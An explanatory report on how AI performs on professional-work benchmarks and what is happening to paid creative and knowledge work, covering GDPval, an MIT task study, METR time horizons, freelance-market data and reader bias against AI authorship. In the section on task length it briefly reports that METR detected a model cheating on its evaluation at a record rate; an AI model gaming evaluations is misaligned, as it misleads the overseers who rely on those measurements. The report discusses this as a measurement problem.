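Scores have risen quickly since then. By February 2026 the best model scored 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for Epoch AI. In April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement doesn't break these scores down by occupation or file type, so it doesn't show whether scores on plain text have caught up.

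In July OpenAI changed the measure it reports. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings from a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another instead of with professionals. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings imply that GPT-5.6 Sol's work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. By November Claude Opus 5.5 led the rankings. These newer models would presumably score above 85% against professionals, but the ratings can't confirm it. An AI model also judged the work in the version that Brand and Burnham describe, and AI judges have overrated newer agents' design work.

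A high score saves less time than it might seem to, because somebody still has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries a model first and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the expert's review time, *w* the model's success rate and *H* the time the expert would need alone. On the 220 tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts but succeeded only 39% of the time, so an expert who tried it first would finish 1.12 times as fast as one who didn't.

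With GPT-5.5's success rate and the same times, the expert would finish about 2.3 times as fast. Even with a model that never failed, the expert would finish only about 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. Experts who came to trust a model would probably check less, but they would risk missing a serious mistake, and the formula doesn't account for the harm from that mistake.

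### Text tasks from almost every trade

GDPval's five tasks per occupation are too few to compare whole fields. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, covered far more tasks but tested only written answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify the O\*NET tasks that an LLM could shorten by at least 10%. They then collected 12,078 self-contained examples of 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five models from a pool of 41.

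People with experience of the work rated more than 60,000 answers on a nine-point scale, based on how they thought a manager would see them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

This table shows the share of answers that were usable without edits in some of the 22 job families, and how long the tasks take people on average.

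| Job family | Usable without edits | Average task length (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
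| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

For mechanics, the 69.0% means only that models can often write up a repair, because the test covers just the written part of the job.

Law came last, as one might expect of a profession built on judgement. But computer and mathematical work, which should benefit most from automatic checks, did clearly worse than social work and slightly worse than arts and design. The gap between computing and the arts is under two percentage points and could easily be chance. Even so, computing shows no sign of the large lead that the checkability explanation seems to predict.

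### Where is the checkable lead?

Computing tasks took longer, which partly explains their lower success rate. In the study as a whole, a task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 points lower. At that rate, the difference in average length accounts for roughly 4 of the 13 points between computing and repair tasks, but only about one point of the gap between computing and the arts.

The job families also mix checkable tasks with other work. A programmer writes code that a test can check, but also advises colleagues on what to build. A social worker's written tasks might include filling in a standard form. AI could have done much better on computing's checkable tasks than on its others, and the difference wouldn't show in the family's average.

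The raters may also have been stricter in some fields than in others. A programmer who spots a bug knows that the answer has failed, while a reader may accept a project summary that is vague but pleasant. Fields where answers are easy to check could therefore score lower in a test like this one, because raters find more of the mistakes.

The most important limitation is the format, a single written answer that each model was told to keep under 700 words. Checks help an AI system most when it can run its code, read the error message and try again, which a single written answer doesn't allow. The word limit itself was probably less of a problem, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words, but it may still have led models to describe programs instead of writing them.

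GDPval gives some support to this explanation. Models in that test worked with files, and several could run code. Transformer reports that experts usually preferred both GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.1's software work to a professional's. But the two tests aren't cleanly comparable because they used different tasks and models, and the software result rests on only five tasks.

Mertens and colleagues compared older models with newer ones and found broadly similar improvements across job families, with only a few exceptions. This finding is harder to reconcile with the checkability explanation. Developers were by then training models heavily on mathematics and code, so computing should have improved more than other fields if that training had mattered much for these tasks. Either the training improved written answers in every field, or its benefits appear mainly when a model can use tools.

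The MIT data could help to settle this if someone rated how easily a person or program could check each of the 12,078 examples, then compared checkable and uncheckable tasks of similar length within the same occupation. Rerunning the examples with tools and no word limit would show how much of any difference between the two groups the original format had hidden.

### How much task length matters

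Mertens and colleagues designed the study mainly to find out how success changes as tasks get longer. They model the chance of success with a curve in which

log-odds of success = *α* + *β* × log₁₀(task length).

*β* is the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) when a task gets ten times as long. For text tasks, *β* was −0.27. The team applied the same method to METR's data on software and research tasks and got −1.08. The table shows what each slope would mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

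| Task length | MIT slope | METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

METR summarises a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. This works well when success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, because the model succeeds on most tasks well below its horizon and fails on most tasks well above it. As models improve, tasks of a given length then go from nearly impossible to nearly routine within a short period, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave".

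With a flat curve, progress is a "rising tide" in which success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. A time horizon is then much less informative, because at the MIT slope, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two points, so a slightly better model appears able to handle tasks twice as long. The team therefore prefers to track success rates, although the length of feasible tasks doubled every 2.7 months when measured by time horizon. The models also often failed on short tasks, and none reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

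The team ruled out some simple explanations for the difference from METR's results. METR's set includes tasks that take people only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones still gave a slope of −0.99. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

They think the kind of task matters more. In software, a single error can ruin the result. If a program has 100 steps that depend on one another and a model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole program works only 37% of the time. But a 20-page report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. This would make long tasks harder in the fields where work is easiest to check, since one small mistake is enough to fail a strict check.

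The test's design may also have made long tasks easier. Suppose a worker needs 20 hours to prepare a recommendation, mostly because the information is scattered across several departments. Once the researchers have put that information into a prompt, the remaining work may take only an hour. GDPval, which asks for complete files, found that success fell steadily as tasks got longer, while the Remote Labor Index found no such decline. So task length matters much more in some kinds of work than in others.

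Measuring time horizons also requires a reliable way to check whether a model has completed a task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the attempts in which it detected cheating.

### The 2030 projection

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent progress continues, the leading models in 2030 will produce usable answers to 88% to 97% of the text tasks in their data, depending on task length. They expect the models to match an average worker's quality on 85% to 96% of the tasks and exceed it on 78% to 91%.

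The projection extends a trend measured from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, when the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. It assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate and that the effect of task length stays the same. The team regards this as a fast scenario because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. A different type of curve gave similar results, but both rely on only about 15 months of data.

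GDPval suggests that the projection could also be too slow. Its best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in about seven months, many times faster than the MIT trend when measured in log-odds. Some of that rise may come from better tools and from developers trying to do well on a prominent test with public tasks. Still, GDPval compares models with experienced professionals, a demanding standard, and models are unlikely to have improved that quickly on complete files while their written answers barely got better.

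Neither result means that AI will do 90% of office work in 2030. The MIT projection covers only tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, with all the necessary information supplied, and it does not predict whether employers will adopt the models.

### Diagnosis, forecasting and persuasion

Job families are only a rough guide to which work requires judgement. Three recent studies compared AI with people skilled at professional tasks that depend on judgement much more directly.

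A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide which questions to ask, which tests are worth ordering and when the evidence is good enough. Microsoft tested these judgements in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

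The emergency cases are the fairer comparison, since a generalist would normally refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist. The AI's lead was still very large on the emergency cases, at 33 points compared with 47 on the journal's. A simulation also leaves out much of what doctors learn from seeing and touching a patient, unless the case describes it. That probably disadvantages physicians more than an AI system, which has never examined anyone.

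Forecasters also rely on tacit knowledge, and may be unable to explain why they chose 30% instead of 40%. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Luck affects any contest with a single winner, so a separate comparison of teams is better evidence.

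That comparison matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

Frey and Osborne used persuasion as one of nine ratings to identify jobs that were safe from computers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence because people had to give up money, not just agree with a chatbot.

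These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can't exercise tacit judgement. They fit the checkability explanation better, because each task has an outcome that somebody can score. A test case has a known diagnosis, a forecast event happens or doesn't, and a listener donates or keeps the money. A developer can therefore check whether a judgement was good even if nobody can explain how it was made.

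Developers can score thousands of a model's forecasts in a day, even though the outcome of a forecast can take months to arrive. They can test the model on events that have already happened, as long as the model hasn't had access to reports of them.

The same feature limits what the three studies can show. Researchers can compare doctors with AI on a diagnosis because the case has a correct answer. It is harder to compare them on whether a frail patient should have another operation, because two good doctors might disagree and nobody would ever learn how the other choice would have turned out. Similarly, a manager who promotes one of two candidates never learns how the other would have done in the job. If AI were much worse at decisions like these, the usual tests would not detect it.

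### Outside the brief

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, an AI system receives one fixed request and delivers its work once. Most professionals learn what a client wants over repeated conversations, and have to keep their employer's policies and plans in mind. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do these jobs from start to finish. They expect people to delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking.

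APEX-Agents comes closest to an ordinary office, because its folders contain duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on it, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though its tasks take people two hours on average and GDPval's take seven. The clutter may explain some of the difference, but its developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI judge marks the results against a rubric, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

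A small experiment within GDPval is more informative. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the context. This could mean that AI mainly lacks information, but it could also reflect weak judgement, because some of the missing material was advice on what to do rather than facts about the client, and deciding how to approach a problem takes judgement.

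GDPval also excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. An AI system might write an excellent legal memo from the transcript of a meeting in which a client mentions a second contract. But GDPval's tasks start from a finished brief, so they don't test whether the system could have got the client to mention the contract.

Physical presence is missing from GDPval for a similar reason. OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, was digital. Registered nurses met that threshold, but GDPval covers only what they do on a computer, so a model could match them on every task without being able to change a dressing.

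Responsibility may be the hardest thing to include in a test. GDPval's main score counts a dangerous instruction to a patient as one loss, the same as an unattractive slide. When other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures, or just under 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a pharmacist or lawyer is responsible for each one.

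## Which creative and professional work is losing paid demand?

A fall in paid work often shows up first on freelance marketplaces, because a client who can translate a document with ChatGPT doesn't post the job, while an employer who needs fewer translators may take years to shrink the department. On these marketplaces, demand has fallen for small, self-contained jobs, including a lot of writing and translation. Among employees, the clearest change is that fewer people in their early twenties work in occupations exposed to AI. Neither pattern closely follows the order in which AI became good at different kinds of work.

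### The first freelance studies

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT came out. Their sample included 92,547 freelancers, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. In the first few months after the release, freelancers in fields exposed to AI, such as writing, got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month, relative to those in less exposed fields. A good record did not protect freelancers, since the highest earners lost the most, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*.

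These estimates use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose translators on a platform got 1,000 contracts a month before ChatGPT and 850 afterwards, while photographers' contracts fell from 1,000 to 920. Translation fell by 15% and photography by 8%, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a fall of 7 percentage points. The 8% represents whatever affected both groups, such as a weak economy.

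This comparison works only if the two trades would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. They might not have if, for example, online writing jobs had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back. Researchers can check earlier years for such differences, but trades that used to follow the same trend can still diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

The comparison can also be misleading if AI indirectly affects the comparison group. Knowledge at Wharton reports that freelancers in threatened fields moved into other categories. If displaced translators take up photography, existing photographers get less work, the gap between the groups narrows, and the method understates the damage. If clients instead use the money they save on translation to buy more photographs, the method overstates the damage.

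Ozge Demirci and colleagues analyzed 1.4 million jobs that clients posted for freelancers between July 2021 and July 2023, whether or not anyone was hired. After ChatGPT's launch, posts for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The fall was about 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development. Posts for image creation fell by about 17% after image generators such as Midjourney appeared.

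A 21% fall in job posts and a 2% fall in jobs per freelancer can both be true. Many posts never lead to a hire, and clients who were half serious about hiring may have been the first to try ChatGPT instead.

### What clients now pay attention to

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, covered a much longer period, from the start of 2021 to March 2026. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who each had at least one contract in 2022. Their exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the highest in the sample.

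After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed category. The gap was 9.6% over the last four quarters of the study, so it was still growing more than three years after the release. Both figures come from a straight line fitted across 102 kinds of work, so neither measures translation alone. For the median freelancer, whose exposure is just over a quarter of the maximum, the line implies a fall of only about 2%.

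The sample leaves out anyone who joined after 2022, so some of the lost contracts may have gone to newcomers. It also leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, which probably hides some of the worst losses.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied what clients look for when they hire. They divided each freelancer's profile into four kinds of information and predicted the number of contracts from every combination of the four. They measured each kind's contribution as the average difference it made to the prediction. The table shows how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed categories, relative to unexposed ones.

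| Information in the profile | Change in its contribution to predicted demand |
|---|---|
| The freelancer's description of their skills | −2.8% |
| Education, past employment and portfolio | −2.4% |
| Ratings and feedback on Upwork | −2.9% |
| Hourly rate | +1.1% |

The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so some had to fall when demand did. The contribution of price rose anyway, which is more surprising. Siddiq and Zhang also found that freelancers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage in exposed categories, where contracts also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Their explanation is that clients expect AI to even out the differences between freelancers, so they see less reason to pay for a better one. This would also explain why Hui and his co-authors found the largest losses among top earners.

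The hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026 rather than from the time of each hire, though Siddiq and Zhang found that rates change little over time. Growing competition could also make clients more sensitive to price. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. Upwork has an interest in presenting freelancing as growing, but if even part of this rise is real and concentrated in exposed fields, clients there have more freelancers to choose from.

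### Small jobs that nobody posts any more

In early 2026 Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Typical examples are translating an ordinary document, designing a poster and writing a few product descriptions. Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories. Posts for writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%.

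Vollna's figures have no comparison group, so they include the effects of everything else that happened to the platform that year. Clients can also invite freelancers privately, and a shift towards invitations would look like a fall in demand.

GigRadar (2026), which sells software to Upwork freelancers, reports that the number of jobs under $500 fell by 12.9% in the second quarter of 2026, while their median price moved by only 28 cents. So clients seem to have dropped some small jobs altogether and kept paying the usual price for the rest. GigRadar also reports that work consisting of a single file fell by 19.9%, while work that needs a live person fell by 1.6%.

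Demand has fallen most for entry-level work. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, their number fell by another 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Clients may be doing the simplest jobs themselves and paying less attention to experience when they hire for the rest, which would reconcile these figures with Siddiq and Zhang's finding that experience counts for less.

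OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork released on 10 November 2026, offers some evidence that people now do work they might once have passed to a specialist. OpenAI classified messages from business users of ChatGPT and found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks from another occupation. A sales manager drafting a leaflet would be an example. The manager might otherwise have hired a freelancer, asked a colleague or gone without one, and the messages don't show which.

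The same study found that AI-related projects on Upwork have larger budgets. This conclusion benefits both OpenAI, which sells a tool that can replace freelancers, and Upwork, which earns money when clients hire them. The larger budgets mostly reflect bigger projects rather than better pay. Compared with other posts of the same type and month, AI-related posts had fixed budgets about 52% higher but hourly rates only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

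Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reported that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. Most of the gap between 40% and 1.5% probably arises because AI-related work is more common in fields that already paid well, though the two figures also measure slightly different things.

New AI work also attracts competition quickly. Contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income from each fell by 13%, according to Huxiu. These figures imply that clients' total spending on this work still rose by about 65%. Some of the newer jobs consist of repairing AI output. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports that such listings are growing rapidly but that freelancers complain clients offer too little for the work.

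### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Employees are harder to study than freelancers because a job contains many tasks and firms adjust slowly. The best current US data come from the payroll company ADP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses them to track 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation when ChatGPT was released. The table shows the average yearly change in employment between then and April 2026.

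| Age of workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over the whole period, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 7% in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew. This age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so its losses barely affect the overall figures.

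Using earlier data from the same source, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations, even after allowing for shocks to individual firms, such as cutbacks at technology companies that hired too many people in 2021. The result also held when the analysis left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

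Other researchers disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern in Denmark but no connection with whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, though, and those that do may differ in other ways.

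Inexperience is a disadvantage in these jobs, although experience seems to have lost value on Upwork. This may be because employers and freelance clients pay for different things. A client buys one finished piece of work, and a freelancer's long record is mainly evidence that the work will be good. A senior employee also supervises people, knows the firm's customers and decides what needs doing, while junior staff spend more of their time on well-defined work that AI can take over.

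### Job losses and a shrinking film industry

Only about 3% of the 1,250 employed American adults in one poll reported losing a job because of AI, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). But a poll of employed people leaves out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another. It also doesn't cover jobs that firms never filled or contracts that clients never offered, and most of the evidence from young workers and freelancers suggests losses of this kind.

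Creative industries have done much worse than the economy as a whole. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that they have lost more than 200,000 American jobs in four years. Film and television lost over 100,000 of these, nearly a third of that sector's workforce, and publishing lost over 70,000. Politano thinks the best sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while live entertainment keeps growing.

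That comparison can't separate AI from other changes that affect screen work but not stage work. Studios have merged and moved production abroad, and viewers spend more time on videos by social media creators. Newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT. AI is a more plausible explanation for the recent downturn in graphic design, which Politano finds followed several calm years. Media companies also have reasons to hide their use of AI, since admitting it can annoy audiences and weaken their copyrights.

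### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI takes over nine of them. The tenth is now the bottleneck task. A worker who needed ten hours for each product now needs one, and can turn out up to ten times as many. The number of workers then depends on sales:

workers after ÷ workers before = growth in sales ÷ growth in output per worker

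If customers buy twice as much, the trade needs a fifth of its workers, and if they buy ten times as much, it needs all of them. The next table shows how employment changes if the price also falls to a tenth, depending on how strongly customers respond to price.

| If halving the price raises sales by | Sales at a tenth of the price | Workers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 3.2 times as high | 32 |
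| 100% | 10 times as high | 100 |
| 183% | 32 times as high | 316 |

Real changes will usually be smaller. If the worker spends six minutes checking each of the nine tasks AI does, a product takes 1.9 hours instead of one, so output rises at most 5.3-fold. The price may also fall by less than the labour cost, because the firm has to pay for the AI as well as advertising and its other existing expenses. Demand is limited too. A company might commission many more advertisements if they were cheap, but it is unlikely to want ten times as many logos.

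OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 921 American occupations. It considers whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person remains central to delivering it or taking responsibility for it, and how much demand would grow if the price fell. OpenAI puts 18% of jobs at relatively high risk of automation, including those of proofreaders and data-entry clerks. Another 24% would be reorganised, as in law and software development, and 12% could grow, as in tutoring. The remaining 46% would change less for now. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the more reassuring findings, presents these groups as possible changes, not a forecast of job losses.

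Pay depends on which tasks automation leaves, as well as how many. In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) studied four decades of changes in American occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the less expert tasks, because the remaining work demanded more skill and fewer people could do it. Where it removed the expert tasks, more people could do the job, so wages fell and employment rose.

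Preparing files for the printer is probably one of a graphic designer's less expert tasks. Designers who no longer have to do it can spend more time on layouts and clients, which should support their pay. If AI also takes over the layouts and leaves designers mainly checking files, many more people could do the job, and its pay would tend to fall.

Upwork's exposed categories partly fit the case in which AI removes expert tasks, since price now matters more there and skill matters less. But the number of contracts has fallen, while Autor and Thompson's results suggest that more people would be doing the work. Both could be true if many of the new, less expert workers are the clients themselves. A shop owner who writes product descriptions with ChatGPT is doing a copywriter's work but won't be counted as a copywriter in any statistics.

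### Demand compared with capability

Paid work is disappearing in a different order from the one in which AI mastered it. If the two orders matched, paid work in research mathematics would be at serious risk and paid work in film production would be fairly safe. The table shows both orders.

| Work | What AI can do | What has happened to paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | Often usable as delivered | Upwork posts down 32% in 2025 |
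| Translation | Readable even for novels, though less even than human work | Upwork posts down 20% in 2025 |
| Software | Often completes tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Fewer young developers, more AI-related projects |
| Graphic design | Good at single images, less reliable on complete projects | Early fall in posts, recent fall in employment |
| Film and television | Weak at professional editing in 2025 tests | Nearly a third of jobs lost in four years, for several reasons |
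| Research mathematics | Proves famous conjectures | No clear effect yet |

Demirci and colleagues found a larger early fall in writing jobs than in software jobs, even though software is far easier to test automatically. This is the main exception to the view that AI will automate easily checked work first. Automatic tests help a developer train a model, but a client has to judge the result without the developer's tools. A shop owner can read a product description and see that it is good enough, but can't tell whether a payment page is secure, and a mistake there could be expensive.

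Translation fits this explanation less well, because many clients can't read the translation they are paying for. Presumably they accept the risk of errors when little depends on the text, such as an internal memo, and still hire a translator for a contract. In both trades, demand depends more on the client's standard than on the best professional's, so it can fall long before AI matches an expert.

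Film and television lost many jobs while AI's abilities in those fields were still limited. Most of the early losses probably had causes other than AI, since The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's launch had little effect on freelance audio and video editing. Better video models could well add to the losses now.

Mathematics is hard to find in these data. None of the 12 broad categories of work in Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork sample is mathematics, and American employment statistics count most research mathematicians as university teachers. Universities hire them partly according to how many students need teaching, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change that number. AI's most famous results date from May 2026 or later, and universities fill most posts once a year, so even if departments decided to employ fewer researchers because of these results, the effect would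 hardly show before 2027.

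## Will people still want human work when AI can match it?

People may keep doing a task that AI can do well for two reasons. Buyers may care who made the work, as many readers do with a novel, or someone may have to answer for the result, as a lawyer does for a court filing. In most experiments, readers rate writing lower when they believe AI produced it, but there is little evidence that they will pay more for a human author. Rules about responsibility are harder to avoid, though some require only a person's approval, which can take much less work than the task itself.

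### Same text, different author

Raj, Berg and Seamans tested whether readers care who wrote a text by giving people the same writing and telling them different things about its author. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports their 16 experiments with 27,491 people. ChatGPT wrote the samples, which included poems and short stories. People who were told that AI had written a sample, or helped with it, rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Readers saw the AI's work as less authentic. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

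This design isolates the effect of the label, but readers in a bookshop choose between different texts. They could still choose an AI story despite a 6% penalty for its label if they liked it enough. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured the effects of label and text together in *Bot or not*. In the published version, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, which was sometimes false.

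Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than human stories for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and believing that a person had written a story added a further 3%, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers thought a person had written. If the two effects add up, a correctly labelled ChatGPT story would still score about 3% higher for quality than a correctly labelled human story. But the study used only three stories from each side, so the lead may reflect those particular stories more than a general difference between human and AI fiction.

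The penalty doesn't appear in every study. *Know Your Author* found no reliable difference when readers learned who had written a story. Still, 16 experiments with over 27,000 people are substantial evidence for the penalty, and other researchers have found the same pattern. The penalty can also hurt human writers. In a study described in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), people gave poor ratings to stories they thought were AI-written, even when a person had written them.

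### Thirty versions of a bus ride

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about an argument on a bus in 99 different ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these from the English translation for *The human-authorship halo* (2025) and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles, such as science fiction, Cockney and a sonnet. They asked 556 people to each compare five pairs of human and AI versions and pick the passage that better matched the style. Some people saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names and others saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

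| Authors' names | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on a pair of passages moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3. Both passages had labels, so the experiment can't separate a bonus for human work from a penalty for AI work. Some of the effect on people may also come from Queneau's fame, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin found the AI models just as biased with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but didn't test those labels on people.

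One of the styles bans the letter "e", which GPT-4's attempt used nine times. When the passages were correctly attributed, 38.7% of people chose GPT-4's, but only 18.2% did when they thought a person had written it. AI models chose it more often when it was attributed to a person, with the share rising from 28.9% to 63.9%, and one model's response praised the passage for leaving out the letter throughout. Only about 30 people saw each version, so the evidence is weak, but people may be less influenced by the named author when a style has a rule they can check.

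In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by every model in the group. Swapping the names made a judge change its choice in 32.5% of cases, usually with reasons that fit the new choice. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary when it appeared under his name but called it excessive when it appeared under an AI's name. Anyone who uses an AI to grade creative work should hide the creator's identity from it.

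### Ratings and money

Readers who rate an AI story poorly may still want to know how it ends. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with 654 Americans in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. Everyone began reading the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had.

Abel and Johnson interrupted the story halfway through and asked readers what they would give to read the rest. Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of typing work. Abel and Johnson told them that an amount would be drawn at random, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would give that amount and read the ending, so nobody could gain by overstating or understating what the ending was worth to them.

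The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but clear drop. But readers offered almost the same amount of money and time under either label, with differences of 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and they spent about as long reading. When asked directly, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Even these readers offered about the same whether they were told the author was a human or an AI.

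Readers' ratings predicted their offers only loosely, which makes the gap between the two less striking. A reader whose rating was one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. The drop of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore have lowered the average offer by about 1.3 cents, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The result is good evidence against a large premium for human writing but only weak evidence against a small one.

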